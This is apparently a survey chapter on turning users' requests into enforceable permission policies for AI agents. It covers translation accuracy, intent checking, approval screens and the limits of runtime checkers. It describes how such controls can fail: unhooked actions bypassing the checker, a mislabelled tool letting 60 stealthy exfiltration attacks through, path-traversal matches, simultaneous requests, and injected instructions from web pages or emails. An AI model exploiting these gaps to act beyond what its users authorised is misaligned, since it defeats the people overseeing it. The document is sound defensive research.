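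Even when instructions are complete, it is hard to tell whether a translation is faithful. Two of the researchers inspected the slices for all 100 tasks and judged every one correct. In one of these tasks, the user has moved house and wants to change her standing order to pay her new landlord. She also wants to return a payment of 10.00 that she just received from a friend. The printed rule for the standing order looks for an order that already pays the new landlord. An order that still pays the old landlord would not match, so the rule would block the change she asked for. The task succeeded in the tests, presumably because the test data already contained a matching order. The refund rule picks the first incoming payment of exactly 10.00 among the ten most recent transactions, whoever sent it. If a stranger had also paid her 10.00, the rule could send the refund to the stranger.

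Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors will nearly always block a legitimate call rather than allow a wrong one, because a wrong rule would allow a wrong call only if it happened to match the call's amount and recipient. This is convincing for calls that an attacker chooses, but less so for honest mistakes, because the agent and the translator read the same sentence, perhaps with the same underlying model, and may misread it in the same way. An agent looking for the friend's payment could easily pick the same wrong transaction that the translator used to write the rule.

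PAuth also leaves the agent little discretion. It calculates what each argument should be and checks the agent's argument against it, so it suits tasks that determine every argument. The traveller would be happy with any of several flights, so to use PAuth she would have to ask for something like the cheapest one that lands before ten.

### Choosing from existing permissions

Many organisations already have a list of permissions, called scopes, and a translator can choose from it. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose user wants a list of the search services in a cloud account. The agent requests the scope for listing search services, but also the scope for listing subscriptions. A typical authorisation server grants both if they are on the agent's list of allowed scopes, because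 it never receives the user's request. In the Cisco team's design, a trusted intermediary passes the user's original words to the server, which compares them with each scope the agent requests.

They built two matchers. The first has a language model describe the ideal tool for the task, then converts this description and those of all real tools into vectors. It accepts the requested tool if its description is the closest match to the ideal one and similar enough. The second gives a language model the task and the requested tool's description, and asks whether the tool is suitable.

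Both assess each tool separately, which works less well when a task needs several tools together. A tool for reading calendars may look irrelevant to "book a table for the team", even though the agent needs it to find a free evening. El Helou and colleagues report that the limits of matching become more apparent as a task requires more scopes. They also warn that granting only what seems necessary may block tools the agent turns out to need, whereas conventional access control tends to permit too much.

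Permissions can also be derived from the agent's plan. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes two systems that do this. MiniScope selects permissions that cover a proposed plan, while DRIFT derives a sequence of tool calls with limits on their arguments and can revise both during the task. A plan shows what the agent needs, but not whether the user would accept the plan. In the survey's example, an assistant preparing a report can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service. Both produce the same report, but using the hosted service discloses the records to another organisation. If permissions are based only on the plan, the agent can determine its own permissions through the plan it chooses.

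Developers can also train a model to grant less access. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes an agent that divides the work on a land boundary dispute among three subagents, which examine satellite images, survey data and the legal definition. The trained agent gave each subagent fewer tools and a smaller part of the workspace than the untrained version did, and the task still succeeded. This is one case chosen for illustration, and it does not show that the user would have set the same limits.

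Choosing from a list guarantees that the output is a valid permission, but F can then be no more precise than the list. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, state this limit as an equation for translators whose range of possible outputs is fixed in advance. Let E be the event that this range contains a definition equivalent to the intended one. Then

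P(correct) = P(E) × P(correct | E) ≤ P(E)

A translator can give the right answer only if that answer is among its options. No list of fixed scopes contains the right answer for a request involving a quarter of a bank balance, so P(E) is zero however good the language model is.

### Accuracy in temporal logic

Temporal logic allows a stricter test than most notations, because a program can decide whether two formulas are satisfied by exactly the same sequences of events. Schön and colleagues count a translation as correct only if it is equivalent in this sense to a reference formula. For instance, an instruction to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2 should become

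◇street_5 ∧ □¬parking_lot_2

where ◇ means "at some point". They tested two leading general models and a small translator of their own that runs on a robot's hardware.

| Test set | Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands, from a 2025 dataset | 678 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested formulas about colours | 1,992 | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
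| Commands for a mine rover | 599 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The figures for the two large models come from one run each, and Astra ran at a low reasoning setting. The mine commands combine eleven families of requirement that the researchers designed, so the high scores there reflect a controlled vocabulary. The colour set contains 249 formulas with nested operators, each worded in eight ways, and the best model got about a quarter of the set wrong.

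The small translator selects from fixed options, so it always produces a valid formula. On the errands, its options could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas, which puts P(E) at 99.4%. Its overall accuracy was 80.0%, so it chose correctly about 80.5% of the time when the right formula was available. Nearly all of its errors were therefore misreadings, and a richer notation would hardly have helped.

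A valid formula can thus be wrong, and other work finds a much larger gap between validity and correctness. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a translator whose output was well formed in 93.7% of cases but equivalent to the reference in only 27.8%. The best general model in that comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, reached 15.4% equivalence. The test sets and models differ too much to compare these figures with those for the robots, but together the results show that translation accuracy has no single value.

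It is also hard to tell in advance which sentences models will mistranslate. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models handled most requirements in its benchmark almost perfectly, including one rated hard. But they often failed on a plain sentence saying that only the person who started a group call may talk and everyone else may only listen. The formulas tended to cover the speaker or the listeners but not both, and a formula that omits the listeners doesn't stop them from talking.

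Scoring is also less certain when the names in a formula aren't fixed. One translator may write *approval* and another *manager_consent* for the same event, and a program cannot match the two. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which covers specifications of what groups of agents can bring about, therefore counts exact matches and has a language model judge the rest, which makes its accuracy figures depend partly on that model's judgments.

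All of these tests compare F with a reference formula, which stands in for what the user meant. Instructions about "street 5" and "parking lot 2" leave little unstated. For a request like the rebooking, the accuracy figures would not measure whether F captured anything the instruction left out, such as the traveller's dislike of hotel nights.

### Errors that leave a valid policy

In authorisation, whether an error wrongly grants or wrongly denies access matters as much as how often errors occur. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) examines security errors in particular. The study used a Claude model to translate 372 written access rules from an existing dataset into Rego, a language for policies that software can enforce. In one condition, the model received each rule with a single prompt. In the other, a pipeline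 split each rule into parts such as subject, action, resource and condition, restricted the model to the organisation's vocabulary, and returned errors for correction. The pipeline also ran fixed checks based on the rule's wording. For example, if a rule mentioned "their own records", the generated code had to compare the record's owner with the person asking.

The single prompt produced a correct policy for 15.3% of the 372 rules, and the pipeline did so for 50.3%. Most of the failures were rules that never became policies. The single prompt yielded code for only 77 rules, and the pipeline rejected 166 as lacking a clear subject, action or resource, although the dataset's annotations listed all three.

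The security figures come from the 77 rules for which both methods produced code, and the counts are small. The single prompt got five of the eight prohibitions wrong (the study's 62.5%), and the pipeline got one wrong. The single prompt also left out the ownership condition in three of the five rules that depended on who owns a record, and the status condition in four of the nine that depended on a status such as "pending". The pipeline omitted none of these conditions. That is a clear improvement on this dataset, but the fixed checks cover exactly these two kinds of condition. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy have not yet added checks for others, such as "during business hours".

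They describe four common errors in direct translation, all of which tend to permit too much. The last row of the table adds the case where no policy is produced.

| Error | Example | Effect on F |
|---|---|---|
| A role replaces a particular person | "The assigned nurse" becomes any nurse | Over-permission |
| A condition disappears | "For their team" is missing from the rule | Over-permission |
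| A prohibition has no active rule | The code refuses by default but never forbids the action | Over-permission once another rule allows the action |
| The default refusal is missing | A request that matches no rule gets no answer | Over-permission if the software treats no answer as consent |
| No policy results | The model returns no code, or the pipeline rejects the sentence | Under-permission if the system refuses by default |

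The third error is the easiest to overlook. A policy that refuses everything by default stops nurses from changing prescriptions only as long as no other rule allows it. If an administrator later adds a rule that lets all clinical staff edit patient files, nurses will be able to change prescriptions, because no rule makes an exception for them.

Syntax checks miss these errors because a compiler never compares the code with the original sentence. A rule that lets any nurse view the record compiles just as well as one that lets only the assigned nurse view it. If an allow rule requires conditions c₁ and c₂, deleting c₂ leaves a rule that permits everything it did before and usually more, so F grows. Deleting a condition from a prohibition makes it forbid more instead. If "nurses may not change a prescription once the pharmacy has filled it" loses its second half, nurses can no longer change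 any prescription. A translator that tends to drop qualifiers will therefore make permissions too broad and prohibitions too strict.

Running test cases helps more than compiling, but the pipeline in this study generates the tests from the same extracted parts as the policy, so a condition missed during extraction is missing from both. The pipeline also adjusts the cases that should succeed until they satisfy every condition in the generated rule, so they cannot reveal a condition that shouldn't be there. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy state that passing the tests does not prove that the policy fully matches what its author meant, and they plan to generate the tests independently.

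A logic solver can check every combination of circumstances that a policy distinguishes, while tests sample only a few. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts policies for agents, and a solver searches for any case in which a draft would violate a safety requirement. Somebody writes the requirements beforehand. One example is a ban on sending data out at the request of an untrusted web page. The solver can show that a policy meets these requirements, but not that it matches what a particular user wants. Administrators still confirm the rules before use.

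In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) also kept people involved in writing policies, which restrict where the data in an action may come from. When a user wants to buy the same shirt again, for example, the product number must come from her order history, so an advertisement in an email cannot supply a different one. A language model drafted two candidate policies for each task from the request and the tool descriptions, and the researchers checked the drafts by hand. They acknowledge that their evaluation may still include translation errors.

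## Checking the definition against what the user meant

Researchers who check translations by hand can usually compare them with a reference answer, but there isn't one in everyday use. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes the problem in terms of an *oracle*, the software-testing term for a source used to judge whether a result is right. A specification can serve as the oracle for a program, but only the user can serve as the oracle for the specification.

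Many users can't read formal notation reliably, so they are often poorly placed to check whether a definition matches what they meant. *Little Tricky Logic* points out that no safeguard catches a misreading, because a tool applies the property as written, whether or not it describes what the user wanted. Developers therefore have to ask the user an easier question than "Is this formula right?" or find a substitute for the user's answer.

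Lahiri uses the term *intent formalisation* for the automatic translation of informal intent into specifications that a program can check. One of his examples is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], while another wants every repeated number gone and expects [1, 3, 4]. The specifications that could settle the matter range from slight to complete:

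- A *test* gives one input and the output the user expects, such as [1, 3, 4] for the list above.
- A *code contract* states a condition that software checks whenever the program runs, such as "every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input".
- A *logical contract* states conditions with terms such as "for all", in a language such as Dafny, so that a verifier can try to prove them for every possible input.
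- A specification in a *domain-specific language* is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it.

The test covers only one case, but almost anybody can judge it, whereas few users can judge the logical contract, which covers every case. Partial specifications can still be useful. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects. For an agent, the counterpart of a test is a single trajectory with a verdict, such as a Wednesday flight with a hotel night, marked "no".

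Intent formalisation differs from *autoformalisation*, which translates an already complete text into formal logic and succeeds if the formula means what the text means. The request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting" is incomplete. It states no fare limit, so a faithful translation would not contain one either. Someone has to find out what the request left open, and Lahiri suggests starting with the points that different models would interpret differently.

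### Testing on known cases

If some correct behaviours are already known, developers can test a definition without asking the user anything further. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it doesn't reject correct behaviour and *complete* if it rejects incorrect behaviour. For F, a failure of soundness is under-permission and a failure of completeness is over-permission. The test has three steps:

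1. Collect some inputs together with their correct outputs.
2. Check that the specification accepts every one of these pairs.
3. Alter the outputs and measure what fraction of the altered pairs the specification rejects.

The third step yields a fraction because an altered output is sometimes correct too, when a task has several good answers.

Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies both conditions even when the lists have elements in common. Automated testing revealed this flaw, and the fix was to require that the result contain an element *if and only if* both lists do. Across the evaluation, the automated measures exposed three wrongly labelled specifications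 and two inconsistent ones that the human reviewers had missed.

The method can only find holes that somebody thought to test for. Suppose the travel department starts with a booking the traveller would like, a Thursday morning flight at $150 more than the original, and changes one feature at a time: a connection abroad, a different cabin, an arrival at eleven, a fare $300 above the original. The four-condition definition rejects all four altered bookings and gets a perfect score. But if anybody had moved the departure to Wednesday evening, the definition would have accepted the booking, including the hotel night. Lahiri acknowledges that the alterations have to resemble mistakes people and AI systems make, and that nobody has a complete list of those.

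### Asking about cases where candidates disagree

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, compares several interpretations of the same request to find informative cases. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests. The system then selects tests on which the candidates produce different outputs, asks the user to answer "Yes", "No" or "Undef", and discards candidates that conflict with the answers. For a request to find the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers "No" has ruled out repeats in the result without reading any code.

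In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged AI-generated code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The effect was large, but the study was small and used benchmark problems. It also measured whether developers could tell right programs from wrong ones, which is not quite the same as whether a specification matched everything they wanted.

The same procedure can compare definitions of a task. Suppose a model drafts three versions of the rebooking rule, identical except for how they limit the cost:

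- A permits a fare up to $200 above the original.
- B permits a fare and hotel bill that together come to at most $200 above the original fare.
- C permits a fare up to $200 above the original, but only for travel on the day of the meeting.

| Booking | A | B | C | Traveller's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, fare $190 more, hotel $150 | Permits | Forbids | Forbids | No |
| Wednesday, fare $20 more, hotel $120 | Permits | Permits | Forbids | No |
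| Thursday, fare $210 more, no hotel | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Not asked |

The first answer eliminates A and the second eliminates B. Two easy questions have removed the hotel night, and no reading of her sentence would have revealed that she didn't want it. But the system never asks about the $210 flight she would have picked at once, because all three candidates forbid it. Comparing candidates cannot expose an assumption they all share. More varied candidates would help, but Lahiri notes that generating enough of them takes too many resources for larger tasks.

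C may also be too strict. It forbids every Wednesday flight, even if the Thursday flights are full and the traveller would rather pay for a hotel than miss the meeting. The system inferred this general rule from her answers about two bookings.

She also may not have had an answer before anyone asked. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive AI systems, distinguishes *underexpressed* intent, where the user has a specific answer in mind but hasn't conveyed it, from *indeterminate* intent, where the user forms a preference only when faced with the alternatives. Showing her the Wednesday flight works in both situations, but in the second it helps create part of M instead of uncovering it. Ram and colleagues also found that current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from firm commitments, so a "No" that she gave without much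 thought would count as much as one she felt strongly about.

### Translating back and translating again

Other checks use language models in place of the user. *Back-translation* turns the formula into plain language and compares the result with the original instruction. Repeated translation translates the instruction several times and checks whether the formulas mean the same thing. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested both in *SCP-NL2TL*. For back-translation, one model described the formula in English and another rated how well the description matched the instruction in logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. For repeated translation, they ran the same translator five times, grouped the formulas by meaning and measured the share in the largest group.

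One of the two main test sets was in signal temporal logic, which adds time intervals and measured quantities to the operators described earlier, and GPT-5.2 got 48% of the translations wrong. The other was in SpaTiaL, a logic for the positions of objects, where a specially trained model got about 15% wrong. The table gives the probability that a check rates a randomly chosen wrong translation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%.

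| Check | Signal temporal logic | SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 63.4% | 87.1% |
| A model compares formula and instruction directly | 63.0% | 89.2% |
| Repeated translation | 65.5% | 86.7% |
| Back-translation and repeated translation combined | 70.6% | 92.0% |

On the harder set, each check alone was only moderately better than guessing. Putting the formula into English before judging it also added little, since a model that judged the formula directly did about as well. Combining the two checks helped because they catch different errors. When repeated translations disagreed, 77.8% were wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. Agreement is less reassuring, because 37.5% of the translations that agreed were also wrong, and a model that consistently misreads the request will make the same mistake in all five translations.

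Such checks cannot resolve some of these errors. Wang, Luo and colleagues found 114 instructions in the benchmark that appeared more than once with conflicting reference formulas. Neither the instruction nor the formula shows which reading is right, and only the person who gave the instruction could say.

Back-translation for a human reader has another weakness, which is that the English can hide a difference between the formula and what the user meant. The formula "¬purchase U approval" would naturally become "Don't buy anything until I approve". The traveller would agree with that sentence, but the program enforces the formula, which also requires that the approval eventually arrive.

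### What a conformal guarantee promises

None of these checks says how often the accepted translations will be right. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to set a threshold with a known error rate. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, apply it to instructions for robots. Their system builds a temporal-logic formula one piece at a time, where each piece is an operator or an atomic statement:

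1. A first language model proposes the next piece ten times. The share of valid proposals that name a given piece serves as the model's confidence in it.
2. The system keeps every piece whose share reaches a threshold. If only one remains, the system adds it to the formula.
3. If several remain, a second model goes through the same procedure, and the system keeps only the pieces that pass for both models.
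4. If several still remain, the user chooses among them. If the right piece isn't there, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

The researchers set the threshold using 99 calibration tasks whose correct formulas are known. For each task, they record the lowest share that either model gave to a correct piece at any step. For a target of 95%, they choose a threshold that would have kept every correct piece in at least 95 of the 99 tasks. If a new task comes from the same source, its lowest share is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions when ranked with the other 99, so the threshold has at least a 95% chance of keeping every correct piece in that task too.

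The promise is

P(φ ≡ ξ) ≥ 1 − α

where ξ is the instruction, φ is the finished formula, ≡ means that exactly the same robot plans satisfy both, and α is the error rate the user tolerates. The probability is taken over tasks drawn from a distribution 𝒟, which nobody needs to know as long as the calibration tasks and the new task are independent draws from it.

In tests on 1,000 robot tasks, mostly fetching and delivering things, targets of 95%, 97% and 99% led to success rates of 94.4%, 96.8% and 99.2%. At the 99% target, the user had to help with only 4% of the formulas, compared with 36.5% without the second model. So the method can roughly meet its targets without interrupting the user often, at least on short instructions about boxes, streets and kitchens.

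But the guarantee holds only on average over tasks. Suppose 95% of requests are routine and 5% contain a nested condition. A translator that gets every routine request right and every nested one wrong meets a 95% target exactly. A user whose request contains a nested condition has no chance of a correct translation, and she can't tell this from the guarantee. Calibrating separately for each kind of request, as Wang, Luo and colleagues do for three levels of difficulty, averages over a narrower set of tasks but leaves fewer calibration tasks for each kind. It still doesn't give the probability that a particular request was translated correctly.

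Whether a translation counts as correct also depends on who interprets the instruction. One instruction in the ConformalNL2LTL data tells a robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street, while delivering a pass from a house to an office. This might mean that the robot can make the delivery at any time, or only after it reaches the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading and counted the second as an error. They acknowledge that performance may suffer if the person who supplies the calibration answers reads such sentences differently from the eventual user. The guarantee therefore covers agreement with the calibrator's interpretation. It also assumes that the user picks the right piece whenever it is offered. The pieces are operators and atomic statements, so users who misread the logic are again a problem.

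Wang, Luo and colleagues offer a related guarantee for accepting or rejecting a finished translation. Their system combines the two checks above into one score and uses it to reject formulas that look too suspicious. The guarantee bounds the *joint risk*, the share of all instructions that lead to an accepted but wrong formula. The bound holds on average over calibration and test samples, so the risk in a particular deployment can exceed it.

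Joint risk measures wrong accepted formulas as a share of all instructions, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be much higher. With a budget of 10% on signal temporal logic, the system accepted 34.7% of translations. Out of 100 instructions, it would accept about 35 formulas, and up to 10 of those could be wrong within the budget, an error rate of 29% among the formulas an agent receives. In a third test, on linear temporal logic, the translator got more than half of the instructions wrong, and the system rejected every translation because no threshold could meet the budget.

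For the traveller, the distribution is the harder requirement to meet. A company could collect past rebookings and have someone write the correct definition for each, but those definitions would contain that person's assumptions about hotel nights. Conformal prediction can measure how reliably a translator reproduces the judgements in its calibration set, but the oracle must already have made those judgements.

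### Approval before the task starts

The most direct check is to show the user the definition and ask for approval. McGuinness (2026), in *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0*, a draft proposal for extending the OAuth protocol, makes this a formal step:

1. The agent's software submits a structured description of the task, with a goal in plain language, the resources it needs, an expiry date and optional limits.
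2. An authorisation server derives a list of concrete permissions from it, called the Authority Set.
3. The server displays these permissions to the approver, with the goal and limits as context.
4. If the approver consents, the server records the task and computes two *hashes*, short digital fingerprints, one of the description and one of the permissions.

Under the draft, approval isn't valid if the screen shows only the goal, because nothing in the procedure establishes that the permissions match the goal. The server must also make clear how broad a permission is, so "invoices.*" has to appear as every action on invoices. If the permissions change before the approver consents, the server must get consent to the new list.

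These rules are sensible, but they require close reading by the approver, as the draft's own example shows. The goal is to reconcile third-quarter invoices and post adjustments under $500. The server derives one permission to read invoices issued in that quarter and another to write journal entries of up to $500. The second permission is too broad in ways that are easy to miss. It doesn't require the entries to relate to those invoices, so it also covers an unrelated $400 entry. It also doesn't limit the total, so the agent could post a hundred such entries. The description does say that every adjustment should reference a source invoice, but only under "success criteria", which the server must not use to derive or limit authority under the draft's rules. An approver would have to notice that this condition is missing from the permissions even though it appears elsewhere in the record.

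The hash of the permissions is the same whether the approver skims them or studies them for ten minutes before clicking "Approve". It can later prove which permissions she accepted and expose any alteration, but it doesn't record how the server displayed them. A companion draft adds a fingerprint of the displayed information. That fingerprint can show what was in front of her, and stronger authentication can show who she was, but neither shows how carefully she read the permissions.

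Her approval is evidence that M equals F only to the extent that she understood what she approved. Holding her to whatever she signed may be a good rule for assigning responsibility within a company, but M and F can still differ, because she might well object the moment she saw an unrelated $400 entry. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, includes the "human weak link" among its security principles, meaning that designers should expect some users to allow harmful things because they misunderstand a permission prompt.

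As well as listing permissions, an approval screen could ask about a borderline case: "The agent could post a $400 entry unrelated to any of these invoices. Is that acceptable?" A user can answer that more easily than they can judge whether a constraint is missing. Someone or something still has to come up with the case, and the disagreement method could help with that.

### Restricting language and policy

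*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes to make the translation itself verifiable, so that less depends on the approver. The paper asks for *mutual entailment* between the natural-language source N and the formal policy P. In every situation that can arise in the deployment, the two must agree on what the agent is allowed to do. Because natural language is ambiguous, any automated judgement of this agreement can itself be wrong. The paper therefore breaks the task into three open research problems:

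- *Grounding* means fixing what the terms in N refer to, such as which data are "sensitive" and which websites are "trusted".
- *Checkability* means restricting N, P or both until a program can compare them reliably.
- *Synthesis* means building a translator with a known bound on how far P can still diverge from N, and updating the policy as the instructions change.

Checkability is the most practical of these. Suppose a travel system accepts only sentences of the form "Rebook [trip] to arrive before [time] in [cabin] for at most [amount] more". Engineers could write fixed code that turns each slot into one condition, and verify that code once. The traveller can then read the sentence and the program can enforce the conditions, without a language model having to judge whether the sentence and the conditions match.

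But the sentence has no slot for hotel nights, and N and P would both allow the Wednesday flight. Restricting the language makes it easier to show that the policy matches the text but also limits what the text can express, so some of the gap moves from the translation to the instruction. In Lahiri's terms, mutual entailment is a standard for autoformalisation. The paper itself acknowledges that whether a policy captures the intended constraints remains an open problem.

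The approach seems most promising for tasks that many people repeat. If several travellers complain about unwanted hotel nights, the company can add a slot for hotel nights, and everyone who books later benefits. A person who asks an agent for something unusual doesn't get this help, because nobody has yet learned which slots that request needs.

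## What the guarantee says and what it assumes

Suppose the traveller has approved a definition of her rebooking, and a program now checks every step the agent proposes against it. In return she gets the relative guarantee, which is that the agent's trajectory, τ, stays inside F:

τ ∈ F

This depends on three assumptions:

1. *Every action passes the checker.* The agent has no other way to affect the world.
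2. *The checker is correct.* It lets an action through only if the trajectory so far, with that action added, is one that F permits.
3. *Recorded actions have the effects attributed to them.* If the log shows a ticket bought for $190, the airline charged $190.

The proof is by induction on the number of actions. Before the agent acts, the trajectory is empty and breaks no rule. Each further action goes through the checker, which passes it only if the longer trajectory is still permitted, and the action then has the effect that the checker assessed. The trajectory is therefore permitted after any number of actions.

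This argument doesn't depend on the agent's training or motives, so it holds equally for an agent that has misread the request and for one that an attacker has taken over. This is the main attraction of enforcement. But M doesn't appear in the argument either.

Tsai and Bagdasarian make a claim of this form for Conseca, their system that writes a policy for each request. They trust the user's input, the context the developer marked as safe, the code that generates and enforces policies, and the developer's integration of the agent. If that trust is justified, no tool action executes outside the current task's policy. They call it a "fundamental" limitation that a policy is only as good as the generator's understanding of the user's preferences, of social norms and of what the task requires. The guarantee holds even for the policy that let Alice's agent send confidential notes to colleagues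 under any subject line containing "urgent".

### Where the assumptions can fail

The guarantee requires every action to pass through the checker, which security engineers call *complete mediation*. Whether this happens depends on how the system is built. In Conseca, the developer installs the hooks that send each proposed action to the checker. If the developer forgets a hook, some actions can bypass the checker, and no policy can prevent that. Similarly, if the rebooking agent held the traveller's card number, it could enter the number in any web shop, and a checker placed in front of the airline's system would never receive the purchase.

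A checker with the right rules can still apply them wrongly if requests arrive together. Muruaga's scheme forbids certain combinations of actions, such as reading confidential documents and sending external email in one session. Suppose two subagents ask at the same moment, one to read and the other to send. If the checker compares both requests with the same history, it finds no conflict and approves both. Muruaga therefore assumes that the checker handles requests one at a time. His scheme also has milder settings in which the declared intent doesn't limit the agent, because actions outside it go ahead with extra logging or a flag.

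The third assumption failed in one of Muruaga's own tests, on a collection of 400 attack tools. His checker evaluates a tool by the type of action assigned to it. It applied its rules correctly, but two kinds of tool that send data out of the organisation were wrongly labelled "write", so 60 of the 200 stealthy attacks got through. With the correct label, an existing rule against combining reading with external sending would have stopped them.

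Even when a label is accurate, the result can be unexpected. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a rule that lets an agent delete only paths matching "/tmp/.*", which is meant to cover anything in the folder for temporary files. The path "/tmp/../home/alice/taxes.pdf" also matches. Linux treats ".." as an instruction to go up one folder, so the rule would let the agent delete Alice's tax return unless other code cleaned up the path first.

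### An approval for one exact action

The world can also change between the check and the action. The checker approves a fare of $190, and by the time the agent pays, the airline wants $230. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, a specification from a Chinese security company, try to close this interval for high-risk actions such as payments:

1. The system starts from a structured *intent object*, which records who is asking, for what purpose, within which limits, and which details the agent may fill in.
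2. The agent proposes one concrete action with every relevant detail fixed. For a rebooking, that would include the flight, the passenger and the price.
3. A checker compares the action with the intent object, with two layers of policy and with the evidence they require. The lower layer can add restrictions but can't remove any. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence leads to a refusal.
4. If everything passes, the system may issue an *execution grant*, a single-use permission for that action alone.
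5. When the agent uses the grant, the system checks the conditions again, carries out the action and marks the grant as used, all in one indivisible step.

Buying the ticket at $230 is a different action from buying it at $190, so the old grant doesn't cover it. The indivisible step is the hard part because it depends on the airline's computers, which would have to accept an order of the form "sell at $190 or not at all". Wu and colleagues state the requirement and leave the mechanism to whoever deploys the system. They did test the single-use rule, using grants stored in a computer's memory. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded. They don't present this as evidence that a real deployment would be secure.

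Wu and colleagues are also unusually clear about what their specification leaves out. It assumes that the deployment provides complete mediation, intact inputs and faithful execution of the approved action. It doesn't cover the translation of the human request into an intent object, because it begins once that object exists. A successful check shows that an action conforms to the object, but they say explicitly that it doesn't show that the object captures the request. The Wednesday evening flight could therefore receive a flawless grant, for the exact flight at its current price, even though the traveller would have to pay for a hotel.

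### What "only restricts" proves

Muruaga proves a theorem that sounds as if it might reach further. He calls it *intent refinement*. Besides the administrator's standing scope S, with its resources R and action types A, each session has a declared intent, Ψ, with its own resources R_Ψ and action types A_Ψ. The theorem is that if

R_Ψ ⊆ R and A_Ψ ⊆ A,

then every action that Ψ admits is also one that S admits. The proof is immediate. An action that Ψ admits uses a resource in R_Ψ, which is also in R, and has a type in A_Ψ, which is also in A. Muruaga sums it up in the phrase "intent only restricts, never widens".

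The guarantee is useful protection against bad translation, because no declaration, however badly filled in, can give the agent a resource or an action type that the administrator withheld. But the standing scope is usually far larger than any one task needs. If it covers both email and payments, a declaration for "summarise my inbox" that lists payments by mistake still satisfies the theorem.

The theorem also concerns single actions, and for sequences the phrase isn't true. Muruaga allows a declared intent to lift a forbidden pair of action types if it explicitly authorises both. He writes the pairs that remain in force as

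X_eff = X \ O(Ψ)

where X is the full list of forbidden pairs and O(Ψ) contains the pairs that the declaration lifts. Suppose X forbids reading confidential documents and sending external email in the same session, and a user asks the agent to send a contract to a client. The declaration has to list both reading and sending, so the pair drops out of force for the whole session. The agent could then read some other confidential document within its permitted resources and send that as well. Every action involved was already permitted by itself, but the declared intent has added trajectories to F.

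Muruaga discloses this override, and it is hard to see how the contract could be sent without it. He limits the danger by fixing the declaration before the session starts, so the agent can't lift more pairs during the session, and by not letting the declaration lift the longer forbidden sequences. Still, a mistake in the declaration can expand what the agent is allowed to do, and the theorem seems to rule out that kind of mistake.

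### What a checker cannot enforce

A program that blocks actions can stop a premature purchase, but it can't make the agent rebook the trip. *Defining Liveness*, a 1985 paper by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, gives the general distinction. If a trajectory violates a *safety property*, there is a point after which no continuation can satisfy that property. "No purchase before approval" is a safety property, because once the agent has bought a ticket too early, nothing it does later changes that. A *liveness property* is one that some continuation would satisfy, whatever has happened so far. "The trip eventually gets rebooked" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of trajectories is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

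"Safety" in this sense has little to do with harm, so "never book an aisle seat" counts as a safety property. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 proposal for AI systems with mathematical guarantees, uses the word in its broader sense and states this in a footnote.

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered mechanisms that monitor a system's steps and halt it when the next step would break the policy. He showed that they can enforce only safety properties. Such a mechanism can use only the steps taken so far, so if a violation never becomes final at any particular step, the mechanism has no point at which to intervene. The policy must also permit the shorter trajectory that halting produces.

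The rebooking definition doesn't yet meet this last requirement. It contains only trajectories that end in a suitable booking, and an agent that the checker halts midway hasn't booked anything. For the guarantee to hold, F must also contain the unfinished trajectories in which nothing forbidden has happened yet, but the traveller may not accept all of those. If the agent cancels her old ticket and the checker then refuses every new one it tries to buy, she has no flight even though the agent has stayed inside F. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a more dangerous example, a self-driving car whose controller somebody switches off in traffic, and recommends a trustworthy backup system that can take over and bring the car to a safe state.

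For the traveller, it is enough that the agent never cancels the old ticket before the airline has confirmed the new one. This rule about order is a safety property, so a checker can enforce it, and she still has a ticket wherever the agent stops. Not every duty can be recast as a safety property. Armesto and Kolb's definition, for example, requires the agent to release a fare hold if its attempt to reach the traveller fails. A checker that can only refuse actions can't make that happen.

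The converse of Schneider's result doesn't hold, because halting the agent can't enforce every safety property. A deadline such as "Release the hold within 24 hours" is a safety property, since the violation is final once the time runs out. But halting the agent can't prevent the violation, because the time passes anyway.

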